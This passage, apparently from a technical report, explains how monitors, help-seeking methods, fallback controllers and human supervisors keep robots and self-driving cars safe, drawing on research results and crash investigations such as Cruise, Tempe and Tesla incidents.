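Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 20 fail. Its monitor detects 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the successful runs. It will raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If it failed in 400 of the 1,000 runs, the same monitor would raise 360 true alarms and 30 false ones, so 92% would be real. If it failed in only 2 runs, less than 4% would be real. As the robot improves, each alarm is therefore less likely to be real, unless the monitor improves too.

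This matters when reading the published results, because researchers usually test monitors on robots that fail often. In Park and colleagues' real-world tests, the robot failed in more than a third of its runs. They averaged their results over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. At 20%, a monitor on the robot with 20 failures would raise 196 false alarms. If it still detected 90% of failures, only 8% of all its alarms would be real.

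For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate in the first example would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%. Alternatively, a slower monitor could review each alarm. If a vision-language model correctly judged 83% of both the true and the false alarms, about 15 true alarms and 8 false ones would remain, so 64% would be real. However, the review would reject three true alarms and could delay the others by several seconds. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

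The acceptable share of false alarms depends on how disruptive each alarm is. A robot loses little time by pausing for two seconds to look again, but a person who has to walk across a factory for every alarm may start to ignore the alarms.

### Monitoring a car

A driving system also has to monitor the equipment and information it relies on. It can compare its sensors with one another. If lidar detects an object 30 m ahead and a camera with a clear view detects nothing, one of them may be faulty or dirty. It can also compare the road with its map. If the lane lines appear half a metre from their mapped position, the car may have misjudged its location, or someone may have repainted the road.

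Checks for rule compliance, like those in Waymo's validation layer, compare the car's planned path with speed limits, traffic lights and stop lines. They don't need examples of past failures, but they will fail to flag a path into a closed lane if the software has not recognised the cones. There are fewer written rules for a robot working in a kitchen, though its developer can add some, such as a speed limit when a person is within the robot's reach.

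Cars also have less time for slow checks. The vision-language monitor that Park and colleagues tested needed 2.3 seconds for one judgement, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 68 m. A game agent can often pause until the answer arrives.

A monitor that raises one false alarm per thousand miles would raise 4,000 a week in a fleet that drives four million miles a week. If each one made a car brake hard, the monitor would itself become a hazard.

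### Failures that are confident and look normal

When a robot reaches for a milk jug in the cup's usual place, the scene is familiar, so the features stay close to their average. The model's plan also stays the same, so successive action chunks agree. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss such failures, including when a robot ignores its instruction or confidently stops too early.

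A classifier might detect that the robot has the wrong object if its training data included similar mistakes. A vision-language model has a better chance because it can compare the object with the word "cup", but it can be wrong too. In one case, Guardian judged a grasp successful when the robot had failed to pick up a plate. A weight sensor in the dish rack could detect the missing plate without using images.

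Hide-and-Seek and ReAP can also miss dangerous behavior when the robot succeeds, because they learn from whether it completed its task. If the robot delivers a pan of hot oil by swinging it past a child, the recording is labeled "success" and the monitor learns that the movement was normal. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their monitor alone to keep people safe, since it offers no formal guarantee.

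Silent failures are hard to count because nobody investigates a run without an alarm. In the example with 1,000 runs, two of the 933 silent runs are failures, or about 0.2%. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 1,500 silent runs without finding a failure to show that the rate is below 0.2%. Testers can learn faster which failures the monitor misses by staging them. They can swap the cup and the jug, change the instruction or put the plate out of reach, and record how often the alarm sounds.

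## Choosing whether to continue, stop or ask a person

After an alarm, an agent can continue, slow down, retry the last step, hand control to a simpler controller, stop, or ask a person. Zheng and colleagues also suggest restricting the agent's region of operation. Continuing is sometimes the right choice, because most alarms on a reliable robot are false.

### Comparing the options by expected cost

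One way to choose is to estimate the cost of each option and take the lowest:

expected cost = k + p × r × D

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, and *D* is the harm if the failure happens. For each option, *r* is the chance that a real failure still does its harm, and *k* is the loss the option causes even if the alarm is false.

Suppose a household robot is carrying a glass of water when its monitor warns that the grip may be slipping. If 27% of such alarms are real, as in the previous section's example, and a broken glass would take the owner 30 minutes to clean up, then *p* × *D* is 8.1 minutes. The values of *k* and *r* in the table are guesses, which a developer would replace with measurements.

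| Option | Fixed cost (*k*) | Chance of dropping a slipping glass (*r*) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 min | 100% | 8.1 min |
| Slow down | 0.5 min | 60% | 5.4 min |
| Retry: put the glass down and grip it again | 1 min | 15% | 2.2 min |
| Let a simple controller lower the glass and leave it there | 3 min | 10% | 3.8 min |
| Stop and hold still until someone comes | 3 min | 80% | 9.5 min |
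| Ask, and hold still until someone answers | 2 min | 60% | 6.9 min |

The robot should retry. Stopping is the worst option because a slipping glass keeps slipping after the arm stops. If fewer than about 4% of alarms were real, carrying on would be better than retrying.

The best choice also depends on how severe the harm would be. If the glass holds scalding water and a child is standing below it, the harm might be equivalent to 3,000 minutes. The expected loss is then about 123 minutes for retrying and 84 for the simple controller, so the robot should use the simple controller and accept a longer interruption for a smaller chance of a spill.

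The rule needs the probability that an alarm is real, which a monitor's score usually doesn't give. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such alarms are real, so the developer has to count how many alarms with that score are. Many people would also object to measuring the harm of a child's burn in minutes. A developer can instead set a maximum chance of injury, rule out every option that exceeds it, and choose the remaining option with the smallest expected loss.

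Asking the owner helps little here because she has no more information about the grip than the robot has. Asking is more useful when the owner knows something the robot cannot observe, such as which of two glasses she wanted.

### KnowNo and the two bowls

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo for robots whose language model plans in words. It works as follows:

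1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software discards every option that scores below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

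Scoring letters avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which is also used for the alarms in the previous section. The developer marks the right option in sample scenarios and sets the threshold from the scores the model gave those options. In new scenarios of the same kind, the set then includes the right option at or above the rate the developer chose.

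Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer has 99 scenarios and permits 15% errors. The threshold is then the 85th highest score that the model gave to a right option, say 0.30. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else 0.10 in total. Both bowls score above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the owner had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might have been 0.92 and 0.04, and the robot would have acted without asking. Permitting only 5% errors would lower the threshold, perhaps to 0.10, and the robot would ask more often.

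If the model wrongly gives the metal bowl a score of 0.90, the robot will put it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee allows such errors in up to 15% of scenarios, whether the robot starts a fire or fetches the wrong apple. A developer therefore has to forbid dangerous actions separately or give them a stricter threshold.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots, one sorting toy food in several steps and one doing single tasks in an office kitchen. They compared it with two alternatives, acting without help and "Simple Set", which adds options until their combined score reaches a chosen total.

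| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans and asked less often than Simple Set. But in the kitchen the robot finished only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee assumes the arm can carry out whatever step the planner chooses. The robots also needed help in most trials, but the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less.

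The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that people can give wrong or uncertain replies when a question is hard to answer. Their system chooses a question by how well it separates the candidate objects and how easily a person can answer it. It identified the right object in 88.5% of cases across 120 scenes. For the two bowls, asking "the blue one or the silver one?" may work better than asking about materials.

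### Asking for help with a movement

A VLA generates a long series of motor commands. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) explains that the model's errors often build up gradually through drift or misalignment. KnowNo's multiple-choice question, in which a model chooses among four sentences, therefore has no direct equivalent for a VLA.

Karli and colleagues studied π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs movements as a string of tokens, as a language model outputs text. They measured the model's uncertainty about each token and trained a small network to recognise patterns in it that call for help. An expert had labelled each step of the training runs by whether the robot's action contributed to progress. On familiar real-robot tasks, the network's predictions matched the expert's labels on 89% of steps, compared with only 46% to 50% for conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score.

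The kind of label affected how often the robot asked for help. A network trained on the expert's step labels requested help at 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones. A network that learned only from whether each run succeeded requested help at 11% and 1%, but its first request in a failed run came later, at about the eighth step instead of the sixth. A two-step delay may not matter when a carrot is slipping, but it could when the robot is holding a knife, so the better choice depends on the harm a delay could cause.

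A robot should also ask for the right kind of help. If it's unclear which bowl the robot should take, one sentence from the owner is enough, but if it keeps missing the bowl, someone has to guide its arm. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that separates these cases. The system samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each with a world model, and uses a vision-language model to describe the results in words. It then applies a KnowNo-style threshold to the descriptions, along with the option "none of the above".

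If one description remains, the robot makes that movement. If several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct the movement, and the correction becomes training data. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over methods that do not calibrate the vision-language model. The weak point is the world model, because such models often predict a completed grasp when the real gripper would have missed, as the section on testing showed. The robot would then act when it should have asked.

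Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set a limit on failed tasks and minimise requests for help within that limit. Their R2-VLA system estimates how far the model's next action is from what an expert would do, and asks for help whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. It tests candidate thresholds on calibration tasks and keeps those with so few failures that meeting the limit is unlikely to be due to luck. It then picks the one that leads to the fewest requests.

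For example, suppose the limit is a 20% failure rate and there are 200 calibration runs. A threshold with a true failure rate of 20% would produce about 40 failures. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the developer can accept at most 30. If the developer tries 20 thresholds, one of them may look good by chance, so the maximum falls to 24, or 12% of the runs.

In simulated LIBERO tasks, R2-VLA raised π0-FAST's average success rate from 62.8% to 72.0%, with expert help at 49% of decisions. Asking for help equally often but at random moments raised it to 65.5%, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right time. The system met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task suite, although the targets for long tasks were only 35% to 40%.

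These results are further from practical use than KnowNo's because the "expert" was a second trained model that supplied an action instantly, which no person could do for half of a robot's decisions. Liu and colleagues also found that stored corrections reduced later requests, but the threshold needed recalibrating after each new correction. *CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce requests by fine-tuning a language-model planner with KnowNo-style sets, so that fewer options remain.

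### Letting a checked controller override a learned one

People often respond too slowly to prevent an accident, so engineers may give the override to software. In the Simplex architecture, which long predates VLAs, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the machine, and a simple controller with proven behaviour stands by. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the capable controller's proposed actions. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system stable and safe, possibly at the expense of performance. It might only be able to brake, or to lower a glass onto the counter.

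*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies this design to systems that use large learned models. Its monitor checks whether the design's assumptions still hold, whether the machine still satisfies its proven safety conditions, and whether it is approaching a situation where tests found failures.

The guarantee depends on switching in time. Every simple controller has a recoverable region, the set of states from which it can still keep the machine safe. Suppose a wheeled robot moves towards a wall at 1 m/s, needs 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slows at 2 m/s². It covers 0.2 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.1 m before the next check, so the module must switch when the wall is 0.55 m away.

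If spilled water halves the wheels' braking force, the robot needs 0.8 m to stop. A module that still switches at 0.55 m can let it hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s, even though the proof contains no error. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that the safety of a switching rule is limited by how well engineers have characterised the states from which a system can recover.

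For the guarantee to hold, therefore:

- the model of the machine must match its actual weight, brakes and grip;
- the sensors must report the state correctly, including every obstacle that matters;
- the module must switch before the machine leaves the recoverable region, allowing for every delay;
- the simple controller must still have power, working motors and a processor that the learned model cannot crash or overload.

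Sensing is the hardest condition to meet in an open environment, as the white lorry example showed. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. A rule for distance to a wall is much easier to write than one for "do not give the child the wrong pill".

### When stopping causes harm

Unlike pausing a game, stopping a physical machine is a manoeuvre that can go wrong. It did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from reports Cruise commissioned.

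The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its front left wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, with her still underneath, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the car dragged her about 20 feet. It reached 7.7 mph. Her trapped body made a wheel spin, and the software responded by stopping the car. Koopman writes that without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

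The engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors behind the manoeuvre, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's location. It classified the crash as a side impact, although a camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

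The car was right to stop the first time, but it caused further injury by trying to find a better place to stop. A car that has just hit something should allow for the chance that a person is underneath, even if its sensors detect nobody. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is whenever that chance exceeds 0.01%.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see from the video that the car had hit a pedestrian, but it was already pulling over. If the car had waited a few more seconds, it might not have dragged the pedestrian.

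A self-driving car's fallback has to depend on the road and on what has failed. "Never move after stopping" would be a poor rule for a freeway, because a car with a failing sensor may be safer if it continues slowly towards the next exit than if it stops in its lane, provided it can still detect what is ahead. Suppose a driver approaches from behind at 65 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. To avoid a collision, the driver needs a gap of about 104 m if the car is stationary, but only about 50 m if it is moving at 25 mph. If a lorry hides the stationary car until it is 80 m away, the driver will hit it at about 41 mph.

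An emergency stop can itself be dangerous on a walking robot. A wheeled robot on a level floor usually stays upright when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to balance and can fall. Someone who presses the stop button because the robot is too close may make it fall on them. If a 60 kg humanoid's center of mass is 0.8 m above the floor, a fall releases up to 470 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from almost 10 m.

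It would be safer for the button to start a controlled crouch and cut the power once the robot is down. This means trusting software for another second or two, so the crouch should run on a separate, simple controller. The crouch works only while the robot is still balanced, so the robot's makers also need to soften or slow the fall if it loses balance. The hands need their own rule, because a gripper that opens when it loses power will drop the glass, while one that stays locked could keep hold of someone's fingers.

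## Supervising from inside the vehicle or beside the robot

In Waymo's freeway tests, a specialist sits behind the wheel and can brake without waiting for a video link or a request for help from the car. The specialist has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the car is about to do, choose a response and carry it out before anyone gets hurt. Someone with a stop button standing beside a robot has to do the same.

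Supervisors take time to understand that they need to step in, partly because the agent usually handles the situation by itself. Suppose a car at 45 mph is approaching stopped traffic and would normally start gentle braking 67 m away. A driver who sees that it hasn't may spend a second making sure it isn't going to brake and another second moving a foot to the pedal. The car is then 27 m from the traffic and needs 29 m to stop, so it hits the last vehicle at about 11 mph. A driver who always brakes without waiting will avoid that crash but will also often interrupt the car when it was about to brake.

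### Why rare failures are harder to catch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most.

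Lost skill and lost awareness need different remedies. A safety driver who has hardly steered for months may be out of practice, which training can correct. But even a well-trained driver who has ignored the traffic for ten seconds doesn't know what is in the next lane.

Research on monitoring supports the claim about awareness. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. It also cites a finding that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, but their recent evidence comes mainly from people using chatbots and coding agents, so it applies to drivers only by analogy.

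Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on a test programme. A car that averages 25 mph and needs its driver to intervene once per 1,000 miles needs one intervention in a 40-hour week. If engineers reduce the rate to once per 50,000 miles, it needs about one in a year of full-time driving. Suppose the driver catches 95% of failures in the first case but only 50% in the second. Uncaught failures then fall from 50 to 10 per million miles, a fivefold improvement, even though the car itself fails 50 times less often.

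### How long a takeover takes

The largest body of evidence on response times comes from experiments in which a person takes control from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

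The table gives the average differences found within studies that compared two conditions directly. Differences marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
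| The car requests a takeover, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Request by sound or by vibration instead of only by sight* | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

A slow takeover can still be a good one. People given more time to take over tend to use it, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that linked longer time budgets to slower but better takeovers. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took almost 20 seconds on average to take over.

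These times show only when drivers touched the controls, which they can do before they understand the road. A driver can brake within two seconds of an alarm without knowing that a lorry is close behind, or swerve into a lane without checking it. In their slides on the same analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that it did not measure the quality of takeovers. Zhang and colleagues describe one earlier review that judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate. Both figures are far above the 2.72-second average.

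Martens and Zhang also warn that averages hide the slow drivers who are most likely to crash. For example, suppose that individual times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and have a typical long tail (a log-normal distribution). One driver in 20 would then need about 5 seconds or more, and one in 100 would need at least 6.6. Designing for the average would give nearly half of drivers too little time.

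The experiments may overstate how quickly supervisors react. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car requested a takeover, whereas a safety driver often has to notice the failure without an alert. Participants also knew they were in a driving experiment, while a real driver may have gone months without an emergency.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel.

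According to the NTSB, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

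The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. But the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, as it prepared to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable collision, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

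If the car had immediately braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been more than 30 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore not have been enough without also changing the limit on how quickly braking built up.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about a second before it and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash. Drivers in the experiments took roughly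 that long on average to take over, usually after an alert.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in separate track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

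Until about five months before the crash, a second operator sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave that task to the driver, which let it run more cars. A second operator could have noticed the hazard or the driver's phone.

Uber had a camera facing the operator but seldom checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in about eleven months. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received an award for her performance.

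The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency doesn't fully explain her behavior, because she streamed a television show throughout the trip, while research on complacency also covers people who are trying to pay attention. Rest breaks can help operators whose attention drifts, but they won't prevent an operator from choosing to watch television.

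### Driver-monitoring cameras and Tesla's supervised system

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system that alerts the operator after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a supervisor. The timeline of the Tempe crash suggests that, with a three-second limit, such a system would have given the operator her last alert about three seconds before impact. She needed to be braking hard 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, so the alert would have left her about 0.9 seconds to respond.

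The alert would probably have come too late to prevent the collision on its own. But the system would also have sounded about seven times in the preceding three minutes, and if she had behaved the same way on earlier trips, the supervisor would have received reports on them. A camera is therefore more useful for ending a habit than for preventing a collision at the last moment.

This problem is harder for carmakers because they neither train nor employ their drivers. Some driver-assistance systems check for force on the steering wheel, which a person can apply while reading a phone. A camera can track the driver's eyes and eyelids, but this doesn't show whether someone looking at the road understands what is happening there. After a 2016 crash in Florida, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 cars to find better ways to sense a driver's engagement.

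Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with the system engaged. Investigators have not confirmed this, though the car's logs could show what the system was doing. If his account is correct, the attention checks failed to keep him awake or stop the car, and the system failed to respond to cones, flares and flashing lights.

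One of several NHTSA inquiries into the system examines whether the software detects when glare, dust or other obstructions have degraded its cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver. In March 2026 the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, following nine crashes, one of them fatal. The issue is central to supervision because drivers who rely on a warning will not get one if the system fails to detect the problem.

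A separate inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. It covered 2.88 million Teslas and started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six reports, a car entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. These counts come from complaints and crash reports, so they do not measure how often the system runs red lights or how often drivers stop it from doing so.

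NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. In June 2026 it opened a probe after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In July, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in what may be the same crash, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). An override can be a mistake or can prevent a crash, so investigators need a record of both the driver's inputs and the system's commands.

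### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The monitor could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or brake pedal. Stopping helps if a passenger has a foot out of the door, but if the car is drifting towards a cyclist on a fast road, a small turn of the wheel might be safer.

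A stop control is also too drastic for minor faults. Videos from the launch showed cars speeding, and a monitor who can only stop the car might reasonably let it continue at 5 mph over the limit. In October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis were speeding in school zones. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026), the case is based on three videos and four incidents, with no reported crashes, and is not yet a formal investigation.

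Little is public about how often the monitors intervened. Tesla doesn't disclose the size of its robotaxi fleet, which NHTSA estimates at about 1,000 cars. A count of interventions would be hard to interpret without the miles driven and the reason for each one. A falling count could mean better driving or less attentive monitors.

### Guards, switches and minders for robots

A fence whose gate cuts power to the robot arm when opened protects factory workers without relying on anyone's attention. Its main weakness is the restart, because a technician may still be inside when a colleague closes the gate. The reset button should therefore be outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell.

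Technicians sometimes have to work inside the fence to teach or repair a robot. A hold-to-run control lets the arm move, usually at no more than 0.25 m/s, only while someone presses it. Many portable controllers add a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. On a two-legged robot, either action should start the controlled crouch described earlier.

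Where people and robots share a space, speed-and-separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as someone approaches. A simplified version of the minimum distance is:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here *v_h* is the person's walking speed and *v_r* the robot's speed towards the person. *T_r* is the time the system takes to react, *T_s* the time the robot takes to stop, *B* the distance it covers while stopping, and *C* a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

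Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. With a margin of 0.2 m, the minimum distance is about 1.1 m. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s and brakes at the same rate, the minimum distance falls to about 0.5 m, so the robot can keep working at that speed with the person closer.

This check should not depend on a VLA, because a VLA can react too slowly. By the earlier calculation for π0.7, the robot may not respond to a hand entering its workspace for about 0.7 seconds. That delay raises the minimum distance at full speed to about 2.7 m, which is more than many kitchens allow. A separate certified sensor that stops the motors directly can react faster and needs no information about the task.

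A human minder can notice that a robot is about to put a metal bowl in a microwave, which none of these devices can detect. The minder is more likely to notice if the robot moves slowly and displays its next step in words before acting. One minder can supervise several robots if they ask for help reliably. If they don't, a minder who watches four robots in turn sees each one only a quarter of the time.

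Better displays don't always improve supervision. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways of showing people what a web-browsing agent had done. In a final study with 12 people, a new display helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was small and did not involve a robot, but robot makers should measure both how many errors a minder catches and whether the minder likes the display.

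### Shifts, attention checks, practice and controls

Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to ten hours. It later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and restored the second operator. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. These measures are sensible, but a four-hour limit alone would not have prevented the crash, because the operator was about two and a half hours into her shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes. Shift limits need to be combined with attention checks that someone reviews.

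Practice should continue after initial training. Uber's three-week course had included motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalking pedestrians, and the operator had since completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Regular exercises in which testers deliberately introduce faults would give supervisors more failures to find than normal operation does. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A car company can introduce faults in a simulator or on a closed course, and a robot company can make a slow-moving arm reach for the wrong cup.

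These exercises also provide the intervention rate needed for a reliability target. If a supervisor catches 27 of 30 injected faults, the estimated rate is 90%, but the true rate could be from about 73% to 98%. The rate will probably be lower on an ordinary day, because people watch more closely when they expect a test. Testers can reduce this bias by scheduling the faults at random, many hours apart.

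The controls should match the time available to intervene. A driver with three seconds needs a brake pedal and a steering wheel within reach, while a minder with half a minute can use a spoken instruction. When there is less time than a person needs to react, the response has to be automatic. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the moment of the original impact. The car could not stop before reaching the woman's path, but in most of the variations the braking slowed it enough for her to get across.

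## Supervising vehicles and robots from a distance

Nobody inside a driverless car can brake, so people help it from centres that may be thousands of miles away. Some provide remote assistance, sending information or advice while the car controls its own motion. Others do remote driving, which means they steer, accelerate and brake from a distance. A slow connection does more harm in remote driving, because a late steering command can send a moving car into a wall, while late advice leaves a stopped car waiting.

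### Advice and control

Waymo's cars send requests to remote assistance staff in ambiguous situations and can reject the advice they receive. The advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", according to a Reuters report carried by Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The car keeps making decisions while it waits, and Waymo says it usually resolves the question by itself.

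Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a similar arrangement. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck has to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. In its reply to the same request, the robotaxi developer Motional says that its car stops and sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan. A remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The car then checks its surroundings again and will not move if something is in its path.

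Waymo also has a tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a stopped Waymo car is blocking a lane, a specially trained member of the company's US event response team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used this tool outside training, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

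Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In a letter quoted in techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, called direct control "the last resort" and said it was always limited in scope and duration. The speed limit matters because a car has 25 times as much kinetic energy at 10 mph as at 2 mph.

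Remote staff are most useful when a situation doesn't require a split-second response. After a Waymo car hit the girl in Santa Monica, it stopped almost at once. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb to wait for the police, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). In the Cruise crash, by contrast, the car began to pull over before its remote staff had time to object.

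### Collisions under Tesla's remote control

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA describe five collisions in which a remote operator was driving. The table is based on Electrek's accounts of those reports, in its article on Houston and in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, and on UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

| Date | City | Speed | What happened |
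|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | The car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, with one minor injury |
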